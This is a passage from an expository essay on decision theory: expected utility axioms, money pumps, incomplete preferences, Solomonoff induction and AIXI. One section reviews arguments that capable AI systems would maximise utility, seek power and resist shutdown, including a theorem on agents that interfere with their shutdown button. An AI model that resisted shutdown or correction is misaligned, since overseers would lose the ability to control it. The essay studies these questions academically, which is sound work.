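Savage's central axiom is the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy now, although he does not know who will win. More exactly, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E fails to occur, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their consequences when E occurs.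 Replacing those shared consequences with others that are the same for both acts must not reverse the preference.

Probabilities then come from preferences between bets. Suppose that after the alarm the robot can win a spare battery by betting either on a fault in the bridge or on ten tosses of a fair coin producing a sequence on some list, drawn from the 1,024 possible sequences. If the robot prefers betting on the fault to betting on a list of 157 sequences, but prefers betting on a list of 158 to betting on the fault, then its credence in a fault lies between 157/1,024 and 158/1,024, or about 15.4%. Another axiom requires these preferences to stay the same if the prize is a new wheel instead of a battery. A continuity axiom makes the states finely divisible, so that longer and longer sequences of tosses narrow the credence to a single number.

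Savage's derivation requires the agent to have a great many preferences. The robot's list had four states (faulty or sound, alarm or silence), and three consequences are possible, which makes 3⁴ = 81 acts. The robot can carry out only four of them, because it can only choose whether to cross after an alarm and whether to cross after silence. Savage's axioms require it to rank the other 77 as well, including an act that results in a safe crossing in every state, even the states where the bridge collapses.

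### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald arrived at expected utility in a different way in the 1940s. He compared policies, which are plans for what to do after each possible observation, by how well they perform in each state. These are the robot's average results for its four policies.

| Policy | If the bridge is faulty | If the bridge is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | −100 | 10 |
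| Cross unless the alarm sounds | −10 | 9.5 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Cross only if the alarm sounds | −90 | 0.5 |

Crossing only on an alarm is a dominated policy, because heeding the alarm does better whether or not there is a fault. Each of the other policies is best for some prior: always crossing if the prior probability of a fault is below about 0.55%, heeding the alarm from there to about 49%, and always waiting above that. More generally, Wald's complete class theorem shows that with finitely many states and the freedom to randomise, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior. Conversely, if a prior gives every state a positive probability, a policy that maximises expected utility for it is never dominated. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as de Finetti's does, but the hyperplane's direction now gives the agent's prior instead of the bookmaker's stakes.

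Wald's theorem comes closer than the other two to showing that an agent needlessly loses something by not maximising expected utility. But it starts from a table that already gives each result a number, so it assumes that the agent can compare any two results.

### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais used two choices to argue against the theory. Savage later presented both choices as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

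| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% feel much alike and 5 million is a lot more than 1 million. No utility function fits this pair of preferences. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring A to B means that

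$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

while preferring D to C means that 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.11 *u*(1).

In the table, A and B have the same outcome as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that last column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. People who choose A and D are letting a shared consequence change their preference, which violates independence and the sure-thing principle.

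Savage himself chose A and D when Allais first put the question to him. After arranging the tickets, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind about D. Allais thought the axiom was wrong. A defender of the theory can also say that winning nothing is worse under B than under D, because under B the agent remembers giving up a certain million. This reconciles the preferences with the theory, but a defender who may always split outcomes in this way can do the same for any choice.

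Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013) keeps the outcomes as they are and changes how the agent combines them. The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, while C scores 0.11² = 0.012 and D scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.020. The agent therefore picks A and D by following a precise rule. If the rule is at fault, the fault has to show up in what happens to an agent that follows it, which is what money-pump arguments try to show.

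### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it wants to make each one. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers, for free, to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

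A diner who foresaw these swaps could keep the penny, because the last swap would bring back the mushroom anyway. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore designed a pump for agents that reason backwards. The waiter first offers onion for a penny. If the diner declines, the waiter offers pineapple for free, and if the diner declines again, a free choice between mushroom and onion. The diner knows they would choose mushroom at the last step, so the middle offer is really a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and they would choose pineapple. The opening offer is therefore a choice between onion for a penny and free pineapple. The diner pays for the onion, although they could have had it for free by declining twice.

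In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) extends the method to the other axioms. The case for independence is easiest to see if the Allais tickets are drawn in two stages. The first stage reveals whether the number is above 11. If it is, the player gets a prize fixed in advance. If not, the player chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. An Allais chooser plans to take the certain million when the fixed prize is a million, but to gamble when it is nothing. Once the player reaches the choice, however, the fixed prize is no longer possible, so the two games are identical. A player who considers only what is still possible will choose the same option in both and so break one of the two plans. Such a player would pay beforehand to remove the later choice, even though sticking to the plan is free.

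This argument works only if the player cannot or will not stick to a plan. Philosophers call a player who sticks to a plan resolute, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Resoluteness seems more plausible for a machine whose designer can fix its policy in advance.

There is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes the nearest thing, in which an agent that regards some disaster as infinitely bad will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This is not a guaranteed loss, since the agent gets a little safety for the penny, though it may look foolish.

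### Preferences with gaps

An agent that faces two options has to do something, but its preferences can still be incomplete. In *There are no coherence theorems*, discussed further below, the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference, indifference and a preferential gap, by testing whether a small improvement to one option creates a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar. No single utility function can represent this gap as a tie, because the album would have to tie both with the egg and with the egg plus a dollar, and the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

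Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and in 1962 he showed that the others still yield a utility function that agrees with every preference the agent has. However, the function also ranks pairs on which the agent has no view. Later theorists used a family of utility functions instead, with the agent preferring X to Y only when every function in the family ranks X above Y. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) gives a theorem of this type for a setting that also covers the probabilities of quantum physics.

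Thornley credits the natural money pump against gaps to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept because it has no preference either way. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

Unlike the pizza diner's preferences, this agent's preferences allow each swap but don't require it. Thornley therefore suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent can keep the album or take something better, but it will refuse the egg without the dollar.

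The policy never forces an agent that can foresee its offers to act against its own preferences. Suppose the policy rules out B, because B is worse than an option A that the agent turned down, and leaves only C, which is worse than B. Everything now on offer is worse than A, so an agent that saw this coming would have taken A. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the trades in advance, and that it can reason backwards from them. An agent that lacks the knowledge or the foresight can lose money even if nothing is wrong with its preferences.

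Others have made the idea more exact. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and proposes a choice rule for agents without them. The agent discards every option that it likes less than some other option, and then discards any survivor that it ranks as exactly equal to a discarded one. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen applies a version of this rule to whole plans, and has the agent pick only plans that no other plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it re-plans at every step, predicts its own later choices, or commits to a plan at the start. (For agents that re-plan under uncertainty, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after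 it.)

One remaining oddity is that these rules make what the agent will accept depend on its history. It refuses the bare egg after giving up the egg and the dollar, but it may take either the album or the bare egg if someone offers it a choice between them.

### Will capable AI systems maximise expected utility?

The dispute over completeness became heated because some writers use these theorems to predict how advanced AI will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in work that includes the talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), argued that an AI system which is not a utility maximiser has vulnerabilities that drain its resources for no benefit, so it would tend to become one. Yudkowsky made the case more broadly. In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for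 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost three apples because her trades follow no single rate of exchange. Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that link every such waste to a failure to maximise expected utility. He argues that a capable system would not visibly waste what it wants, so it should look like a maximiser to human observers. Writers who accept this often add that a maximiser would seek power and resist being switched off.

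Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of these theorems has the conclusion claimed for it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they restrict only credences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes completeness. The cyclic money pump comes closest, but it only rules out cycles of strict preference, and the theorems need transitivity, which is stronger. The egg, for example, is not tied with any other option and is not part of a cycle, yet no utility function represents its owner's preferences.

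In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was oddly strict. Shah also gave a short theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences have no cycles. But as Shah said, an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

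John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?*. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. For example, two friends, John and David, are sharing a pizza. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so if they start with mushroom they may stay stuck there even though both prefer pepperoni. They can do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before, and the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them in, and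 that the process stops only when the agent has become a utility maximiser.

Petersen disputes this, arguing that the committee loses out because it rejects every trade that it does not positively prefer, and that an agent that compares whole plans by his rule would not get stuck. He also proves that, when no new options appear, such an agent cannot accidentally fill the gaps in its preferences as its past choices rule out more and more options. When new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it can fill them. So it seems that gaps need not leave an agent worse off if it has the right rule and enough foresight. None of the theorems bears on whether training would give a real system that rule.

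Bales considers the prediction itself, and his doubts extend beyond completeness. He suspects that the money pump against preferential gaps succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. But he points out that a flaw nobody exploits does no harm, and that a swindler can usually find an easier method than a money pump, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency takes effort that a developer could put into something more useful, and exact maximisation over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. Companies under heavy competition already tolerate cyclic preferences, since their boards vote by majority. If Alice and Bob on a three-person board prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then majority voting ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

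The prediction that an AI system will maximise expected utility might be correct without ruling out any behaviour. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Bales notes that this agent maximises expected utility if it values a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next, and an apple at the end. Thornley's agent, with its history-dependent policy, also counts as a maximiser if its utilities may depend on its whole history. The prediction therefore rules out behaviour only if it comes with limits on what the AI system could value, and the coherence arguments do not supply any. Andrews similarly points out that training language models to be consistent leaves open what they consistently pursue.

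The weaker claim that agents face pressure towards coherence is easier to defend. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends it against the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes such a pressure, suggesting that competition may favour systems that are well modelled as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. It lists the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback. Bales would accept a pressure towards coherence in the situations where exploitation is most likely. That is plausible, but the strength of the pressure depends on markets and training methods.

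Some researchers want to build gaps into an agent's preferences. Thornley proved in 2024, from six assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to press the button itself. He proposes an agent with a preference gap between the two outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorem gives little support to fears of catastrophe without further assumptions, and that designs like this one reduce performance considerably. He also questions the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button. For example, a dog that would rather eat what it has found may still drop it when its owner asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean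 Utilities* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to training data. Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and do not let them reply that the answers are incomparable, so the data contain no gaps, and a perfectly rational person who has to pick anyway can look error-prone.

### Small worlds

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", to explain why he confined his theory to small worlds. Taken literally, the theory carries the first proverb to an extreme, because the agent must choose one plan for its entire life.

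A small world is a simplified version of a larger one. Each of its states lumps together many finer states, so each of its consequences is a gamble in the larger world. The robot gave crossing a sound bridge a utility of 10. Suppose 5% of sound bridges are icy, and slipping on the ice is as bad as a fall. Crossing a sound bridge is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the robot should wait whenever the probability of a fault is above about 4%, not 9%. Its small world gives the right answer only if the 10 already averages over ice and everything else it omits. The robot cannot check this without looking at the larger world. Savage admitted that he had no criterion for choosing a good small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

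In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) consider an agent that tries to form a prior over everything instead of relying on small worlds. They argue that satisfying Savage's axioms is then not sufficient for rationality, because the axioms, like the arguments for coherence, leave the choice of prior open. Nor is it necessary, since an agent often has too little information to form a prior.

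Suppose the robot comes to a bridge of a type that nobody has surveyed. Completeness still requires it to compare a bet on a fault with a bet on any number of coin sequences, and so to settle on a credence. It would cross if it picked 3% and wait if it picked 12%, but it has no better reason for one than for the other. Gilboa and colleagues hold that an agent that declines to invent such a number is not irrational. It could keep a set of priors, such as everything from 1% to 20%, and prefer crossing only if every prior in the set favours it. Here crossing has an expected utility of 8.9 at 1% and −12 at 20%, so the robot has no preference. It still has to do something, and the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that an agent in this position should stay with the status quo, which for the robot means waiting.

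## Where should an agent's first probabilities come from?

The robot at the unsurveyed bridge could keep a set of priors, but an agent that works with a single prior needs a way to choose it. The oldest method is the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives equal probability to possibilities when it has no reason to favour any of them. It worked for Pascal and Fermat because everybody could agree on which ways of finishing the game to treat as equally likely.

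There is often more than one way to divide the possibilities into equally probable cases. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) imagine drawing 1,000 balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white, putting each ball back before the next draw. An agent could give each possible number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, a probability of 1/1,001. It could instead give each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of colours the same probability. Under the first assignment, its credence that the number of black draws will be between 450 and 550 is about 10%. Under the second, it is over 99%, because the great majority of sequences are close to evenly mixed.

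The two agents also learn differently, even though both are coherent, conditionalise, and followed the principle. If the first 100 balls are all black, the agent that started with equal credence in every number expects another black ball with probability 101/102. The agent that started with equal credence in every sequence still assigns probability 1/2, because half of the sequences that begin with 100 black balls continue with a black one. It would assign the same probability after 999 black balls.

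The principle can't assign probabilities to an infinite list of hypotheses, because equal shares of a total of 1 would each have to be zero. A prior over such a list has to favour some hypotheses over others.

Subjectivists accept any coherent prior, a view that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. The prior expresses the agent's assumptions about how the past bears on the future, and any such assumptions will fail in some circumstances. For example, an agent that gives every sequence of outcomes the same probability assumes that one outcome carries no information about the next. This is right for a fair coin, but it prevents the agent from learning the mix of balls in an urn by drawing from it. Objectivists want a principle that gives every agent without relevant knowledge the same prior. Subjectivists can reply that the choice of prior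 matters less as evidence comes in, because agents that all give some weight to the true source will eventually make nearly the same predictions. But the agent in the urn example gives no weight to any mix except an even one, so it doesn't meet that condition if the mix is uneven. Designers also have to give a machine some prior before it has seen any evidence.

### A prior over all programs

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant for every prediction problem. Suppose an agent records everything it observes as a string of 0s and 1s, so that prediction means guessing the next bit. The hypotheses are computer programs that print such strings. They run on a universal machine, a computer that can simulate any other computer given its description, as an ordinary laptop could if it had unlimited memory.

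Now choose a program at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and every extra bit halves the probability. Most random programs print nothing of interest, but some print the string *x* that the agent has observed. The universal probability of *x*, written M(*x*), is the probability that the output of the machine U begins with *x*:

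$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The asterisk means that the output may continue after *x*. The sum includes only programs with no spare bits at the end, since otherwise it would count the same coin tosses more than once.

The agent predicts by conditioning. Its credence that the next bit is 1 is

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose the observations rule out every program with significant weight except two, a 10-bit program that prints a 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the agent's credence in a 1 is 8/9.

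Strings with a pattern get a high universal probability, M(*x*), because short programs can print them. Rathmanner and Hutter compare one thousand 9s in a row, which a program can print with a simple loop, with a random thousand-digit number, which a program has to contain in full. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), and M(*x*) is roughly 2 to the power of −K(*x*). Although Solomonoff began with indifference about coin tosses, the resulting prior therefore favours simple explanations, in line with Occam's razor. It also keeps every explanation that fits the data, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised.

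The source of the data can be random, like a biased coin. Up to a constant factor, M equals a mixture of all the sources that a computer can simulate, with each source μ weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ.

### How many errors it makes

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor's total error is finite. The proof starts from the fact that the true source μ is one of the components of the mixture. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the resulting inequality, which holds for every string *x*:

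$$M(x) \geq 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(*x*)/M(*x*)) is never more than K(μ) ln 2. That logarithm is also a running total. It adds up, over all the predictions so far, how much worse M has scored than the true source on a logarithmic scoring rule. On each prediction, the expected shortfall is at least twice the squared gap between the two probabilities. The expected sum of all the squared gaps therefore has a limit, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives as

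$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \leq \frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{2}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step *t*. If the shortest description of the source has 100 bits, the limit is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so the predictor should make at most about 138 errors of that size in an infinite future.

Each gap in this sum is the difference between the predictor's probability and the true probability. If the source is a fair coin, the predictor learns to assign heads a probability of one half, but it still guesses wrong half the time.

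The bound also doesn't specify when the errors occur. They must eventually die away, but a source could print a million 1s and then switch to something complicated. Such a source has a long description, so the bound allows many errors after the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter report that on an endless run of 1s, the predictor's credence that the next bit is 0 is roughly 2 to the power of −K(*n*) after *n* of them. This credence is slightly higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though tiny in both cases, because a program can specify the rounder number in fewer bits.

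They also give a bound on future errors that accounts for what the agent has already seen. Their example is a source that forever repeats one picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the agent may make a number of errors proportional to those million bits. After it has seen the picture once, it has little left to learn except that the picture repeats.

All this assumes that a computer could simulate the source. If no computer could, M still has a weaker guarantee. On any sequence, its total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant, so M does well whenever some computable predictor does. Agents with shorter lists of hypotheses have a more serious problem when the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

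### AIXI

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to this case and named the resulting agent AIXI. At each step *t* the agent performs an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The programs now read the agent's actions and print its percepts, and the mixture becomes

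$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}*} 2^{-\text{length}(q)}$$

where 1:*m* means steps 1 to *m*, and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. A program may read only the actions up to step *t* before it prints percept *t*, so later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the decision rule, which for this mixture is

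$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI multiplies the total reward of each possible future by that future's weight in the mixture. For each situation it might face at step *m*, it adds up these products over the possible last percepts and picks the action with the highest sum. It then does the same for step *m* − 1, knowing what it would do afterwards, and so on back to the present. Programs that got the past percepts wrong drop out of the mixture, so the rule includes conditionalisation. AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total reward and whose prior is Solomonoff's.

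In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that the theory built around AIXI "seems to be the first sound and complete mathematical theory" of rational intelligence. He also reported that an approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. He and Shane Legg had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by design, because it maximises this expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence in this sense.

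### No computer can run it

Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs run for ever without printing anything and there is no general way to identify them. A computer can approach M(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is the ratio of two such approximations, so it can move up or down as more programs run, and nobody can tell how close it is to the exact value.

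The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable replacement can have the same reach. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing as the next bit the one it considers less likely, or either bit if it considers them equally likely. This sequence is computable, since generating it only requires running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable sequence.

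Solomonoff replied that an uncomputable ideal can still be a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg finds little guidance in this, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, because the proof needs only that every computable source has some positive weight. This seems right, since other positive weights would also give a finite total error, although simple sources might then take longer to learn.

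### Choosing the machine

The length of a program, and therefore M, depends on the machine that runs it. The usual defence is that any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator program of fixed length. If the translator has *c* bits, switching machines raises no string's complexity by more than *c*, so the error bound changes only by a constant, however much data arrives. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists have therefore treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and proposes to count only predictions that hold for every machine.

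But the constant can be arbitrarily large. For any string, however complicated, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. An agent that used such a machine would start out strongly expecting that string, and the theorem would guarantee only that the agent eventually overcomes this bias.

Rathmanner and Hutter want to restrict the choice to "natural" machines, those with a short translator to an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that a search for the most natural one would be circular. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could settle on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option that everyone picks because they expect everyone else to pick it. That would make results comparable, but it would not give the agent a reason to believe what the machine's prior implies.

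Averaging over all the universal machines does not remove the need for a choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives an agent a prior over universal machines as well as over programs, and proves that this produces the same class of priors as before. The agent has to choose weights for the machines instead of choosing a machine. It still has a good deal of freedom, though less than the subjectivist allows, because it must give every computable source some weight.

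### When a bad prior lasts for ever

A bad choice of universal Turing machine delays a predictor, but the predictor recovers because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it may therefore never recover.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is a "hell" environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Some universal machine gives hell 50 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most 1/51, or just under 0.02. If the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is above 0.02, AIXI will follow the policy. While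 it does, hell and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights.

AIXI with this prior can be worse than a coin. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the policy and averages one third, while random guessing would average one half. (If it cared only about its next reward, the threat would have no effect and it would predict well.)

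Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that makes an agent with a limited lifespan indifferent between all its actions. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the actions with a random string before the environment receives them, so on average each action leads to the same results. The 2016 thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

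These machines look contrived. Requiring short translators was supposed to exclude such machines, but it does not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, which can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of only 6 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it is also short because "do nothing" has a very short description.

The proofs undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the top intelligence score only if the test uses the same machine as the agent. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable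 environment that, from the first point where they differ, always gives the policy a reward of 1 and the rival a reward of 0. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

### Exploration and other repairs

One remedy is to make the agent explore. In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that adds bursts of exploration, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. Leike and Hutter point out that it has to try actions that it believes will probably be dangerous or greatly reduce its reward. This standard of optimality also depends only on what an agent can still achieve from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap can count as optimal.

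Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, take exploration further with an agent called AIQI. It predicts how much reward will follow each action without modelling its environment, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and acts at random at a small fixed rate. They prove that it eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward, provided its predictors contain a grain of truth. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below one quarter of the reward scale. AIQI therefore improves on AIXI, but the objection about traps still applies. Suppose one of ten buttons ends all reward permanently, and the agent presses a random button one time in a hundred. It will press the fatal button after about a thousand steps on average, and afterwards it will count as optimal because no policy could do better.

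Some programs stop printing, so M(*x*0) and M(*x*1) can add up to less than M(*x*). AIXI in effect treats the missing probability as the chance of death, with no further reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, with the first counting one half, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. An agent that rescaled its probabilities to sum to 1 would ignore the danger and value the risky policy at 2. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they extend AIXI to utilities other than reward under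 both readings.

None of these repairs lets the original AIXI model a world that contains AIXI. As Wyeth and Hutter note in their paper on embeddedness, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, because it has to weigh up every program on its list and no program on the list can do that. Without some further device, then, a world that contains AIXI is missing from the list. If two AIXI agents played rock, paper, scissors, each would search for a program that described its opponent, but neither opponent would be on the other's list. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) respond with agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. They use a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to put agent and environment at the same level of computability.

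## What if the truth is outside every hypothesis the agent can consider?

A real agent has no reflective oracle, and its list of hypotheses is far shorter than Solomonoff's. Usually no hypothesis on the list exactly describes the source of the agent's observations. Statisticians call a prior misspecified if it gives the truth no weight. Some misspecified priors do little harm, while others lead to bad predictions forever.

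Consider an agent that watches a coin. It assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. Laplace worked out what such an agent should expect. After N tosses with R heads, its credence in heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{R+1}{N+2}$$

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, applies this rule of succession to three sequences. The first comes from a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The agent's credence in heads will be close to 0.70 after a thousand tosses and will converge to the true bias. In the second sequence, heads and tails strictly alternate. The agent has no hypothesis about patterns, so its credence converges to 1/2. No other fixed bias would predict the sequence better, but anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every toss correctly.

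The third sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The agent's credence in heads never settles. It is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and falls to about 1/3 by the end of the longer run of tails that follows. For roughly the first third of each run, the agent favours the wrong side. If it always guesses the side it considers likelier, it makes about 5,500 mistakes in the first 16,383 tosses. An agent that expects each toss to repeat the last one makes 13 mistakes after the first toss.

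A designer who knew about these sequences could add them to the list, but the list will always be missing something. Gelb's reason is that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that is harder to compute than the agent itself, which is also why AIXI is not on its own list. A commenter on the essay replied that an agent can sometimes learn a hypothesis without running it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest fully linked group or the size of its largest group with no links. Both are impractical to compute for large networks, but the agent can submit 100 points that are all linked to one another and see whether the answer is 100 or 1. The reply in the thread was that such cases are contrived, and that no list anyone could write down and learn from is likely to include an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the physical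 world, though the example shows that being hard to compute does not by itself make a hypothesis unlearnable.

### Merging of opinions

The main guarantee for a Bayesian whose list does include the truth is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the agent's. Suppose that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with P-probability 1,

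$$\sup_A \big|\,Q(A \mid x_{1:n}) - P(A \mid x_{1:n})\,\big| \to 0$$

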